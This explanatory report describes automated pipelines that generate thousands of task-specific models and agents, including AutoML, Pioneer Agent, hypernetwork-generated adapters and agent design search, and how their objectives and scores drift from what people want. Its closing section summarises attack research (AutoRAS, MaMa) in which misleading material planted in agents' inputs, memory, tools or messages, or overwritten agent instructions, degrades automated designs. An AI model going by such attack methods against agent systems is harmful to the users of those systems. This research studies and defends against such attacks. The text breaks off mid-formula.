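# Overseeing automated pipelines that generate many task-specific models and agents

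## What these pipelines are and who sets their objectives

An automated model-building pipeline is software that takes descriptions of tasks and produces artificial intelligence (AI) models or agents to carry them out, choosing at least part of each product's objective itself. A company might give it a list of office chores and get back a small specialised model for each one. An engineer building such a model by hand talks to whoever wants it, collects examples, picks a measure of success, trains and tests the model, and decides whether it is fit to use. A pipeline does most of this without the engineer, and once it can do so for one task, it can do so for thousands with little extra labour. Overseeing a pipeline means finding out whether its products do what people wanted, and stopping or repairing the ones that don't.

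The pipeline works in five stages. It first chooses an objective, a precise statement of what counts as doing the task well. It then gathers data, either from existing records or by having another model write examples. Next, it trains a model or assembles an agent from ready-made parts. It selects a candidate, usually by testing several and keeping the one with the highest score. Finally, it releases that candidate to users.

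Automated machine learning, or AutoML, has handled the middle of that list since the early 2010s. It searches for good model types and training settings, typically after a person has supplied the data and named the quantity to predict. Software that tries 500 training settings counts as a pipeline here only if it also writes the target, rather than using one that a person wrote.

Commercial tools now come close to a full pipeline. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells an AI agent that helps customers make custom models. According to AWS's *Transform AI development with new Amazon SageMaker AI model customization*, the customer describes a business goal in plain language and answers the agent's questions, and the agent then writes a specification with dataset guidelines, evaluation criteria, metrics and a recommended model. AWS's *Agent-guided workflows to accelerate model customization in Amazon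 SageMaker AI* divides the work among nine "skills", which are packaged instructions for the agent. One skill defines the business problem, the users and the success criteria, and another selects the starting model and recommends a training technique. By May 2026 the workflow extended to deployment, and AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI launches AI agent experience for model customization* (2026) gave the vendor's own estimate that it shortens months of work to days or hours. A developer still works with the agent on one use case at a time and gets editable code, but the same parts could form a full pipeline if a list of use cases replaced the developer.

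### The basic terms

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A base model is the general model that a builder starts from, and fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on data for a narrower task. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) treats fine-tuning as a function from one set of weights to another. Slightly simplified:

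θ_child = FT(θ_parent, D_task)

Here θ is the weights and D_task is the data for a single task. Repeating the step produces a tree in which the base model is the root and every other model has exactly one parent.

An adapter is a small set of weights added to a base model to specialise it without changing its original weights. The best-known kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which expresses the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. A 4,096 by 4,096 table holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin tables of width 8 hold a total of 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. This reduction is a large part of why making thousands of specialised models is affordable.

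Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The student's weights need not descend from the teacher's, so a tree of parent and child models can omit the connection. This report therefore uses "family" more broadly, to mean all products that share a base model, a teacher, a data source or a template for objectives.

An agent is a model run in a loop with tools. The model outputs an action, such as a web search or a command, and the surrounding software carries it out and feeds the result back. The loop continues until the task ends. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent creates and instructs. A pipeline can make an agent without training anything, by writing its instructions and choosing its tools. For example, Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* (2026) describes a tool that evaluates an agent's behaviour and generates better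 instructions, skills, tools and model settings for it.

### A firm with 10,000 models

Suppose a firm sells back-office software to 200 client companies and offers each of them 50 automated tasks, such as sorting refund requests, summarising phone calls and checking invoices. Its pipeline builds a separate small model for each task at each client, or 10,000 models in total. The 200 models for one task form a family. They share a teacher, which labels their training examples, and a text template, whose blanks the pipeline fills in to write each model's objective.

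The template for refunds might be "Sort each email into *pay*, *refuse* or *refer to staff*, following the refund policy of [client]." The teacher labels a batch of the client's old emails under that policy, and the student trains to reproduce the labels. Nobody at the firm reads all 10,000 finished objectives, though someone may have read the 50 templates.

The firm is invented, and its round numbers make the arithmetic easy to follow.

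### Five layers between a wish and a behaviour

What people want is translated several times before it becomes a model's behaviour, and an aim can be lost at any step. The purpose is what the people who run or use the pipeline want a product to achieve. The instruction to the pipeline is the part of that purpose that somebody wrote down. The task objective is the loss, reward, rubric or instruction that the pipeline sets for one product. (A loss is a number that training pushes down, a reward is one that it pushes up, and a rubric is a written marking scheme.) The score is the measured value that the pipeline uses to compare candidates and decide which to keep. The final step is the behaviour that the product learns.

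| Layer | Refund example | Who sets it for one hand-built model | Who sets it for thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Valid claims get paid fast; hard cases reach staff | The client, in conversation with the builder | The clients and the firm |
| Instruction | "Build every client a refund sorter that saves staff time" | The client, in a brief that the builder can query | One employee, once for the whole run |
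| Task objective | Reproduce the teacher's labels on old emails | The builder | The pipeline, by filling in the family's template |
| Score | Share of 500 test emails sorted as labelled | The builder, who also reads some of the mistakes | The pipeline, sometimes with another model as judge |
| Learned behaviour | Whatever the model outputs for a new email | Nobody directly; the builder tries the model out | Nobody directly; often nobody tries it out |

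In the refund family, half of the purpose is to refer hard cases to staff. Referrals take staff time, so an instruction to save staff time conflicts with that purpose. An engineer who had worked on refunds would probably ask about the conflict. The AWS agent also asks questions, which is a real safeguard, but only if someone is there to answer them, and nobody is in a batch run of 10,000. At the next layer, a client's policy may not mention gifts. The teacher will still label the emails about gifts, and its guesses will become part of the student's training data.

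The score can fail to capture what a client wants. Suppose 30 of the 500 test emails should be labeled *refer to staff* and the other 470 are routine. Candidate A gets every routine email right but never refers anything, so it scores 470/500, or 94 percent. Candidate B refers all 30 hard cases correctly but gets 35 routine emails wrong, so it scores 465/500, or 93 percent. The pipeline keeps A because the score weights every email equally. Many clients would prefer B, since a wrong answer on a hard case may do far more harm than one on a routine case. If the same thing happens across the family, 200 clients receive a refund sorter that never refers a case to staff.

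Even a well-chosen score doesn't determine how a candidate will handle inputs unlike those in the test. Two candidates can both score 94 percent on the same 500 test emails and still treat an email in Polish, or one from a grieving relative, quite differently if the test includes nothing like it.

People building one model by hand also make all of these mistakes. *What I learned from companies training their own models*, from Ben Lorica's newsletter (Lorica, 2026), recounts that the information company Thomson Reuters began with commercial models and fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning. The models got better at the targeted tasks, but other capabilities deteriorated. The company had a team comparing the models with what it wanted from them, and the team moved on to a more thorough method, whereas a pipeline that compared only scores on the targeted tasks would have shipped the first version.

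Another problem arises when the same software writes both the task objective and the score, as the AWS agent can when it drafts data guidelines and metrics from a single conversation. If the agent misunderstands the purpose, the training data and the test may share the misunderstanding, and a high score is then weak evidence that the product is good. A lone engineer can also build one misunderstanding into both, but a client who tries the engineer's model has a separate idea of what it was for.

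Templates have an advantage over hand-building because they make errors uniform. If 200 engineers each wrote a refund objective, they might make 200 different mistakes, and someone would have to read all 200 objectives to find them. With a template, a reviewer can catch a mistake that affects the whole family in one reading and correct it for the next run with one edit. This works only if somebody reads the template and knows the purpose well enough to notice what the template lacks.

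### Three things that resemble a pipeline

A popular chatbot also spreads one developer's choices across many people, but it is a single product with one set of weights, which the developer can test and replace. The firm in the example has 10,000 sets of weights, and testing one refund sorter gives some information about the other 199 but very little about the invoice checkers. The distinction is less clear when a company runs one general model under different written instructions for each customer. That case falls within the subject only if software writes the instructions, because the result is then a set of assembled agents.

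A person fine-tuning one model may automate much of the work and still set every layer of its objective, from the purpose to the score. Tinker, a training service from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, works this way. According to *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the customer supplies the data and the training code, including the loss and the rewards. The service runs four functions, which generate text, compute how the weights should change, update them and save the state. It does not choose what the model is for. However, Thinking Machines Lab writes its training recipes for coding agents as well as for people, and when an agent writes the loss, software is choosing the objective even though the service is the same.

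In self-improvement, a model helps to build a better version of itself, which then helps to build the next, and the worry is that capability compounds across generations. A refund sorter doesn't build other models, and the 10,000th model a pipeline produces need not be more capable than the first. A pipeline can contain a self-improvement loop, for instance if the firm retrains the model that drafts its templates on the scores of earlier products, but it can cause all the harms this report is concerned with without one.

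### The scale of production in 2026

Most of the public evidence comes from Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish open models. Citing the company's summer figures, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* that public model repositories rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026. That is a net gain of about 2,500 a day, so the invented firm's whole output equals four days of growth. The total had passed 3 million by the end of November, according to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI*, from another Chinese outlet, 凤凰网 (2026).

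A few base models account for a large share of the descendants. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August count of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, Alibaba's open model series, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones each day. The pace seems to have held, since 凤凰网 gives a figure of over 170,000 for late November. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports a far higher figure from Alibaba itself, more than 300,000.

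The number of derived models is a crude measure of how many task-specific models exist. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hugging Face ecosystem, counts a model as derived if it starts from another model's weights and is then trained further, merged with other models, or quantized, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. Quantized copies inflate the count because they have no new objective. The count also misses distilled students with fresh weights, which fall outside the definition, and models that companies keep on their own servers, which never reach a public hub.

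It is harder to establish how much of this production is automatic. 凤凰网 reports that in September 2026 about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face came from client software that identified itself as an agent. Such clients created about 3,000 Spaces, the site's hosted applications, in April and 6,500 in September. But repositories include datasets and applications as well as models, and an agent that uploads a model may have followed a person's objective exactly. The counts show that agents do a fair amount of the publishing, but not who chose what the models were for. The corporate projects in Lorica's account, at Thomson Reuters, the coding company Cursor, Cisco, Reddit and others, look more like sustained work on a company's own model than like mass production. None of these sources documents a firm with 10,000 models and machine-written objectives, though the components for building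 such an operation are on sale.

Most of the published models have few users, which limits the harm any one model can do but also leaves few people to notice and report defects. In the summer figures that 华尔街见闻 relays, 85.6 percent of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 percent of repositories drew 99.2 percent of all downloads. The models' written descriptions also offer less help than they once did. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which traced family trees among 1.86 million Hugging Face models, found that descriptions get shorter as models are derived from earlier ones, and rely more often on templates and automatically generated text.

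## How pipelines produce trained models

Over about fourteen years, software took over one decision after another in producing models, and each change also altered what a reviewer can look up afterwards. With AutoML, a person still chose the data and the measure of success, while the newest pipelines start from a single sentence.

### Searching over algorithms and settings

A learning algorithm, such as a decision tree, comes with hyperparameters, the settings that someone fixes before training, such as how deep the tree may grow. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, proposed choosing the algorithm and its settings together, because an algorithm that looks poor at one setting may win at another. They called this the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization problem:

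(A*, λ*) = argmin over A ∈ 𝒜, λ ∈ Λ_A of (1/k) Σᵢ L(A_λ, D_train⁽ⁱ⁾, D_valid⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here 𝒜 is the list of algorithms and Λ_A is the set of settings that algorithm A accepts. The software divides the data into k equal parts. For each part i, it trains on the other parts and measures the loss L on part i. In Auto-WEKA, L is the share of wrong answers. "Argmin" selects the algorithm and settings with the lowest average loss.

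Suppose a client of the back-office firm has 300 labelled refund emails, split into three parts of 100. The pipeline may use two algorithms with two settings each, which takes 12 training runs, three for each combination of algorithm and setting.

| Algorithm and setting | Errors, part 1 | Errors, part 2 | Errors, part 3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, penalty 0.1 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 13% |
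| Logistic regression, penalty 1 | 10 | 13 | 10 | 11% |
| Decision tree, depth 3 | 14 | 16 | 15 | 15% |
| Decision tree, depth 10 | 9 | 18 | 12 | 13% |

The search returns logistic regression with penalty 1. Someone who compared only the first row with the last would have called it a tie.

Auto-WEKA searches over 39 classification algorithms and 786 hyperparameters. Even with at most ten values per hyperparameter, that gives more than 10⁴⁷ combinations, which is too many to try, so the software fits a statistical model that predicts a candidate's loss from its settings. It uses the predictions to pick a promising candidate, trains it, adds its settings and measured loss to a history, and updates the statistical model. It repeats these steps for 30 hours and then returns the best entry in the history. The history is a good record of the search because it lists every candidate tried. People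 supply the labelled data, the list of algorithms and the loss.

The winning model's validation score usually overstates how well it will perform on new data. On a German credit dataset, an Auto-WEKA variant had the lowest validation error of four methods, 19.59 percent, but the highest error on fresh test cases, 28.33 percent. The order of the four means little, because the best and worst differed by only three of the 300 test cases. The gap between validation and test error is more informative. It was about 9 points for Auto-WEKA and 5 for a much simpler method, which tried each algorithm once at its default settings and went from 22.45 to 27.33 percent. A search that keeps the best of many noisy scores selects partly for luck. More data reduces the problem, and Auto-WEKA performed best on all 11 of the largest datasets.

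### Searching for an architecture

Neural architecture search applied the same idea to the layout of a neural network, meaning the number and types of its layers and how they connect. A person first defines the search space, which is the set of layouts the software may consider. A search strategy then picks which layout to try next. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used reinforcement learning to pick layouts. Their method produced a network with a 3.65 percent error rate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, which was about as low as the best hand-designed networks achieved. Other groups used evolution, randomly altering the better layouts and discarding the worse ones.

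The last component, a performance estimate, caused most of the problems. Training every candidate in full could take thousands of GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). Researchers therefore trained candidates briefly, tested them on smaller datasets, or built one large network whose parts all the candidates shared, which cut the compute needed to a few GPU-days. Estimates made with so little compute can favour the wrong layouts. DARTS, a popular method that used a shared network, tended to fill its designs with connections that skip layers, and the finished networks performed poorly.

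Pipelines that make language models now rarely run separate searches for architecture and settings. A pipeline that starts from Qwen or Llama inherits the architecture with the weights. A language-model agent then chooses the settings as part of a wider search, in which it also decides what data to train on.

### From one sentence to a fine-tuned model

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White et al., 2026) describes such a system, built at Fastino Labs around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In its "cold-start" mode, the input can be as short as "fine-tune Llama 3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge", where ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions. Other 2026 projects, including the benchmark PostTrainBench, give agents similar tasks.

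The agent first determines whether the task is classification, extraction or text generation, which decides the format of the training examples and the metric. It then searches the web for datasets and published results. If no public data exists, it has a teacher model write examples. Before training, it builds a validation set of ordinary cases, cases where the model should give no label, and easily confused cases near a boundary. It keeps this set out of the training data.

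Next comes the training data, roughly 65 percent correct examples and 35 percent "hard negatives", inputs that resemble another example but need a different answer. The agent trains at least two versions in parallel and scores both. What it does next depends on the score:

- Below 0.80, it rebuilds the data.
- Between 0.80 and 0.95, it keeps the data and changes settings such as the learning rate.
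- Above 0.95, it adds two or three examples for each remaining kind of mistake.
- If the score falls, it returns to the previous version.

In the paper's notation, the agent searches for the π = (D, H, S) with the highest validation score f(π). D is the dataset, H is the hyperparameters, and S is the learning strategy, such as whether examples include step-by-step reasoning. Auto-WEKA searches only over H and the choice of algorithm.

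On ARC-Challenge, the Llama model started at 5.3 percent, well below what guessing among four options would give, because it wrote free text instead of choosing an answer. Teaching it the answer format raised its score to 61.3 percent, which accounted for 56 of the 67 points it gained overall. Adding reasoning steps raised the score to 68.6, and combining two lines of attempts raised it to 72.6 on the sixth iteration. The next five iterations all scored lower.

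| Task | Base model | Before | After | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | Llama 3.2-3B | 5.3% | 72.6% | 11 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | Qwen3-8B | 91.7% | 93.3% | 13 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama 3.2-3B | about 8% | 43.7% | 10 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | Llama 3.2-3B | about 0% | 48.6% | 9 |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 92.7% | 4 |
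| Spam detection (F1, which balances misses against false alarms) | GLiNER2 | 0.159 | 0.997 | 10 |

These scores come from the same validation sets that the agent consulted after every iteration, so they are inflated by an unknown amount, as the scores on the credit data were. The large gains are probably real, but the 1.6-point gain in the second row is much less certain.

A person chooses the task and the base model and can add constraints. The agent chooses the data and the metric. It also effectively decides when to stop, because it may lower its default target of 0.96 when it concludes that further training won't fix the remaining errors. Of the six results above, only the spam filter's exceeds 0.96. Stopping early was sensible for TriviaQA, where the agent attributed 89 percent of the failures to facts that the small model lacked. But a client who read "target 0.96" in a specification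 might not expect the software to be able to change it.

The agent keeps a log of dataset versions, their composition, quality-control decisions and the results of each iteration. Unlike Auto-WEKA's history, this log includes reasons, but it is harder to replay. In the ARC-Challenge run, the agent used its own judgement to balance trying new ideas against refining old ones, and Atreja and colleagues acknowledge that this sacrifices exact reproducibility.

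The runs with reported costs came to between $3.48 and $54.98 each. At the assumed rate of $150 an hour for an engineer, that is equivalent to between 84 seconds and 22 minutes of the engineer's time. If the firm with 10,000 models had an engineer spend half an hour reviewing each one, the review would cost $75 per model, which is more than the most expensive of these runs.

### Repairing a deployed model from its failures

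"Production" mode starts from a model already in use and a log of its outputs. Each entry holds the input, the model's answer, a corrected answer and a pass/fail verdict. The verdict comes from a scoring program, another language model or a human reviewer, and a human verdict overrides an automated one.

The agent sorts the failures into groups and marks each group as fixable by training or as due to something else, such as an ambiguous input. It then writes new test inputs to confirm that the deployed model has each weakness. It also looks up the model's last training data, because 10 to 20 percent of that data goes into the new mix to keep the model from forgetting it. The new training run starts again from the base model, so a later reviewer can trace a behaviour to one dataset rather than to a series of patches. The agent accepts the result only if it fixes enough of the failures and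 gets no more than two previously correct examples wrong.

One trial used a model that sorts customer requests from the public benchmark CLINC150 into 30 intents. The model sorted 2,546 of 2,999 requests correctly, or 84.9 percent. Many of the 453 failures had a recognisable cause. For example, questions about flight status often begin with "how long", and the model filed 39 of 40 such failures under "time". After one round of training on 1,254 examples, the new model got 450 of the 453 failures right, along with 197 of 198 requests sampled from those the original model had sorted correctly. The agent then added 17 examples aimed at the remaining failures, but the score dropped to 98.5 percent, so it went back to the earlier version.

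Atreja and colleagues summarise this as a rise "from 84.9% to 99.3%", but the first figure covers all 2,999 requests and the second only the 453 failures. The mismatch matters little, because if the 198 successes are representative, the new model would get about 99.5 percent of all the requests right. A more serious problem is that the training data also included corrected versions of the 453 failures. The 99.3 percent therefore partly measures whether the model learned the answers it was given, and the trial doesn't establish how it would do on new requests.

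The agent also ran in seven simulated deployments in which up to 40 percent of the incoming logs contained damaging examples, such as a mathematics problem where "bought" was changed to "didn't buy" but the stored answer stayed the same. The agent's deployed model never got worse on the test in use, which the rollback rule guarantees. A pipeline that retrained on everything ended as much as 43 points behind, but it was a weak comparison because the simulation gave it wrong corrections for about half of the damaging examples. In a separate test on school mathematics where every label was correct, the agent scored 72.2 percent, retraining on everything scored 64.4, and training only on clean data scored 71.2. Filtering out bad data clearly helped, while the agent's more elaborate choices added at most about a point.

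Overriding verdicts is the one strong control people have here, and it works only on entries that somebody reads. The agent also depends on its own tests being set up correctly. In one run, accuracy fell to 11 percent because the evaluation left out a system prompt that the instructions explicitly required.

### Distilling a teacher into many students

Much of the data in these runs comes from a teacher model. Pioneer Agent can use GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-R1, and it generally uses DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and science and GPT-4.1 for code and general knowledge. It can also test the teachers by training a student on data from each and comparing the students' scores. On ARC-Challenge the students scored 68.9 and 68.6 percent, far too close to show which teacher is better. In one comparison on Python functions, using GPT-4.1's solutions instead of the student's own correct answers lowered the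 score from 96.9 to 94.5 percent, so the agent dropped the outside teacher.

A pipeline can also use one model as both teacher and student. In context distillation the teacher sees a document c, and the student must learn to answer as if it had seen it. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the objective as

min over θ_c of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θc(y | x) ) ]

where x is a question, y an answer, θ the original weights and θ_c the student's weights. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. For a choice among labels it equals Σ p ln(p/q), with p from the teacher and q from the student.

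In the refund family, c would be a client's policy and x an email. Suppose the teacher, given the policy, assigns probabilities of 0.70 to *pay*, 0.10 to *refuse* and 0.20 to *refer to staff*. A student that assigns them 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 has a divergence of about 0.07. One that assigns them 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 has a divergence of about 0.31, mostly because it gives *refer to staff* so little probability. If the pipeline had kept only the teacher's top label, *pay*, both students would have counted as equally correct.

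Typically another model also reads the document and writes relevant questions. The pipeline then filters what it has generated. In *Parametric Skills*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had models summarise logs of past work, extract candidate written skills for agents, and check whether the log supported each one. After filtering, the training set contained more than 101,000 skills, including many downloaded from the web. This kind of check can remove an invented step, but it can't add a question that no model generated. For example, if none of the generated emails mentions a gift, the student gets no training on gifts.

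A person still decides which teacher models the pipeline may call. Pioneer Agent treats the teacher as part of the learning strategy S, so a run's settings identify the teacher. But the settings don't necessarily show which teacher wrote each example, which matters because student models can inherit a teacher's defects.

### Writing an adapter directly from a description

The most radical shortcut removes training from the production of each model. A hypernetwork is a neural network whose output is the weights of another network. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) had already used one to produce small adapters from text, and Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, extended the idea to LoRA adapters for large language models. Given a task description t, the hypernetwork H outputs the two thin tables A and B for every layer l that it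 modifies:

{(A_l, B_l)} = H(t), and the new weights are W_l + B_l A_l

The hypernetwork must first be trained once, in the ordinary way. It can learn to reproduce existing adapters, or it can train directly on the tasks, with the error on each task's examples propagated back through the adapter it generated. According to The Decoder's *new method adapts language models without training*, the team used 479 tasks. After that, generating each new adapter takes a single pass through the network, which needs very little compute compared with training one. *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, a summary of the work, reports that generated adapters scored 73.9 percent across eight tasks, compared with 75.8 for conventionally trained ones and 60.0 for the base model alone.

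The person only has to write the description. Sakana AI, the developer, presents this in its own announcement, *Text-to-LoRA*, as a way for non-technical users to specialise models. Less needs to be recorded too, because the description and the exact version of the hypernetwork should be enough to recreate the adapter. A reviewer could read the whole specification for a refund sorter in seconds. However, the method needs no examples of the task, so unless somebody collects some, there is nothing to test the adapter on. A generated adapter can therefore go into use with no score at all, whereas Pioneer Agent does produce scores, though they may be too high.

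Work in 2026 has extended the kinds of input the hypernetwork can use. Doc-to-LoRA trains the hypernetwork on the distillation objective above across many documents, so that it can turn a document into an adapter in under a second. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the adapted model reached 82.5 percent of the score it gets with the passage in its prompt. That is impressive for the speed, but a client might not accept the lower score for a document such as a refund policy.

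Parametric Skills does the same for written skills. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, its adapters beat putting the skill in the prompt by 17.5 to 65.7 points, depending on the base model. The largest gain is partly due to a weak baseline, because that model did worse with the skill in its prompt than with no skill. On SkillEval, which tests skills in longer agent tasks, the gains were 6.4, 0.04 and 2.2 points. The system can also run a loop in which a model writes a skill, the hypernetwork converts it into an adapter, and a verifier accepts the result or sends back comments for a rewrite. People can read the text at every round, but the loop can run without their review.

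*vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from late November that replaces the adapter while the agent is working. A supervisor model reads the log of a failed attempt and writes feedback, which a hypernetwork turns into a new adapter for the next attempt. With a small Qwen model, this method scored 8.7 points higher on ALFWorld than a standard reinforcement learning method and 13.9 points higher than keeping the feedback in the prompt. The system keeps only the most recent feedback in memory, so the reasons for earlier adapters are lost unless an operator logs the feedback separately. Approving the weights at release also wouldn't cover adapters generated afterward.

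Inspecting the weights may require new methods. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that adapters trained conventionally on different documents were nearly unrelated to one another, whereas adapters generated by a hypernetwork shared much of their direction. A tool calibrated on trained adapters to flag unusually similar ones could therefore flag most of what a hypernetwork produces.

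## How pipelines design and spawn agents

A pipeline that assembles agents, rather than training models, can work in two ways. In design search, a meta-agent writes a candidate agent, tests it, stores the result and tries again, and the pipeline releases the best one. In spawning, an agent creates sub-agents and writes their instructions while it is working. Design search produces a finished design and a score, which people can examine before release. A spawned sub-agent may exist for only two minutes, and usually nobody has tested its particular combination of role, tools and instructions.

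### Searching for a design

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, described design search in much the same terms as neural architecture search, with a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function. Most earlier attempts had varied only an agent's prompt. Hu and colleagues let the meta-agent write the whole agent as Python code, so that it could invent new ways of combining model calls. They supplied a framework of under 100 lines, and the meta-agent had to write one function that takes in a task and returns an answer. Their algorithm, Meta Agent Search, has four steps:

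1. Start an archive with known hand-designed agents, such as one that reasons step by step and one that criticises and revises its own answers.
2. Show the archive to the meta-agent, which describes a new design in words, writes the code, and twice reviews the design for novelty.
3. Run the new agent on validation questions. If the code fails, the meta-agent gets up to five attempts to repair it.
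4. Add the agent and its score to the archive, then return to step 2.

The search ran for 25 or 30 rounds. GPT-4 was the meta-agent, and the agents it designed ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. On a multilingual test of school mathematics, the best design it found scored 53.4 percent, against 39.0 for the best hand-designed agent. On reading comprehension, the scores were 79.4 and 65.8, respectively. The gain on graduate-level science questions, from 31.6 to 34.6, was within the margin of error.

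People still chose the tasks and the evaluation function, which measured only accuracy. They also ran the generated code in isolated containers and inspected it by hand. Thirty programs are few enough to inspect this way. The back-office firm would have 1,500 to inspect if it ran one search for each of its 50 task families, and 300,000 if it ran one for each of its 10,000 products.

Hu and colleagues argue that code is easier to audit than a design stored as a network, because people can read code. That seems right, but an auditor has to read the code itself, because agents' names can be misleading. The meta-agent named one of its best mathematics agents "Structured Multimodal Feedback Loop", although the questions were plain text. Hu and colleagues renamed another agent because its generated name was confusing.

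Later systems changed how the search proceeds and what it can build. AFlow uses Monte Carlo tree search, which divides its trials between designs that have scored well and designs it has rarely tried. AgentSquare recombines standard modules instead of writing free-form code. The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the search to the agent's own code. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) also lists two systems, MAS-GPT and ScoreFlow, that train a model to generate a new multi-agent system for each query. Design search and spawning are harder to separate in these two systems, because no finished design exists before the query arrives.

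### Whether the search learns, and when it pays

Meta Agent Search gives the meta-agent every earlier design, on the assumption that it will learn from them. El and colleagues tested this assumption by varying which designs the meta-agent receives before it writes a new one. The cumulative version provides all earlier designs, as in the original. The parallel version provides only the seven starting agents, so each new design is a fresh attempt. The evolutionary version provides the seven best designs so far. For each version, the researchers tested the agent with the best training score on new questions and averaged the results over three runs.

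| Test | Best starting agent | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Multilingual mathematics (MGSM) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The original method did worse than ignoring all earlier designs. Later designs in one run may well have built on ideas from rounds 3, 5, 11 and 12, as Hu and colleagues described, but designs can inherit ideas without getting better on average. El and colleagues conclude that the evolutionary version does learn, but the evidence for this is weaker. Its 15 best designs averaged 53.1 on the training questions, against 51.2 for the parallel version, but the lead disappeared on new questions. The evolutionary search's best MMLU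 agent also fell from 76.6 on the training questions to 65.8 on new ones, another case of a search choosing a design partly because it got lucky.

El and colleagues then asked whether the designs differ in which questions they get right. They listed each agent's score on every question and computed the cosine similarity between the lists. When every answer is either right or wrong, this equals the number of questions both agents got right, divided by the square root of the product of their total correct answers. If two refund agents each sort 400 of 500 emails correctly, and 380 of those emails are ones they both got right, their similarity is 380/400, or 0.95.

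The designs were fairly similar, especially in the evolutionary version. The measure somewhat exaggerates this similarity, since two agents that were each right 80 percent of the time and made unrelated mistakes would still score about 0.80. El and colleagues acknowledge this bias and found similar trends with a second measure. A firm that kept five designs to check one another would therefore get less protection than it would from five independent designs.

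The search also costs money before the agent does any work. Let C₀ be the cost of the search, c_d the designed agent's cost per task and p_d its share of correct answers, with c_b and p_b for the best starting agent. The designed agent is cheaper per correct answer when

(C₀ + n·c_d) / (n·p_d) < c_b / p_b, or n > C₀ / (c_b·p_d/p_b − c_d)

where n is the number of tasks. This works only if the last denominator is positive. Suppose the starting agent costs 1 cent per email and is right 80 percent of the time, while the designed one costs 1.05 cents and is right 88 percent of the time. A $10 search then pays for itself after 20,000 emails. If the designed agent costs 1.2 cents, the search never pays, however many emails arrive.

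In the experiments, only the parallel version of the search broke even, and only on reading comprehension and general knowledge, at about 15,000 questions. The calculation counts a wrong answer only as a wasted call, so a client who loses $50 on each bad decision would break even sooner. A firm can also spread the cost across clients. If 200 clients share one refund design, 15,000 emails come to 75 each. Cost therefore favors one design per family, but any defect in that design would reach all 200 clients.

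### Putting safety into the search

A search that maximises accuracy can produce agent designs that break easily under attack. *AutoRAS* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared agent systems on four benchmarks, with and without attacks that planted misleading material in an agent's input, memory, tool choices or messages from other agents. Under attack, a plain model with no agent design lost 7.6 points on average, while the automated designers AFlow and MaAS lost 14.3 and 18.4. Without attacks, MaAS scored almost 11 points higher than the plain model, but under attack both scored about 50 percent. Other automated designers did better (GPTSwarm lost only 5.5), so fragility isn't inevitable, but the scores without attacks didn't reveal it.

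AutoRAS itself puts robustness into the reward. It writes each design as a sequence of up to 16 symbols. Some of these stand for actions, such as reasoning, filtering or reaching agreement, and others for connections, such as running agents in parallel. A small trained model generates the sequence, a compiler turns it into a working system, and a monitor model reads the log of each run. The reward is

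R = αu + ρ·r_ext + η·r_int − βc

Here u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and c is the cost of the run. The term r_ext shrinks with each breach of a safeguard, and r_int shrinks with each internal failure, such as stopping too early. Yue and colleagues gave both terms a weight of 0.1. Training makes the probability of generating a design proportional to its reward, so the generator can keep several good designs. The monitor also writes comments on what went wrong, and these comments feed into later designs.

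AutoRAS averaged 74.3 percent without attacks and 72.1 percent with them. The written comments seem to matter more than the reward term, r_ext. Under attack on MMLU, removing the comments lowered accuracy from 82.4 to 71.9 percent, while removing r_ext lowered it to 76.5 percent. Giving robustness a larger weight also lowered accuracy, so whoever sets the weight has to decide how much accuracy to give up. The monitor also makes errors. It agreed with human annotators on 94.9 percent of 900 judgements and disagreed on about 46.

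Those figures measure wrong answers, whereas an agent with tools can also do damage. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, treat the search as a game in which a designer commits to a system and an attacker then looks for the worst thing to do to it. The attacker may overwrite the instructions of a limited number of agents, one in the main experiments. The designer tries to maximise

E[ q(τ_β) + η·s(τ_α) ]

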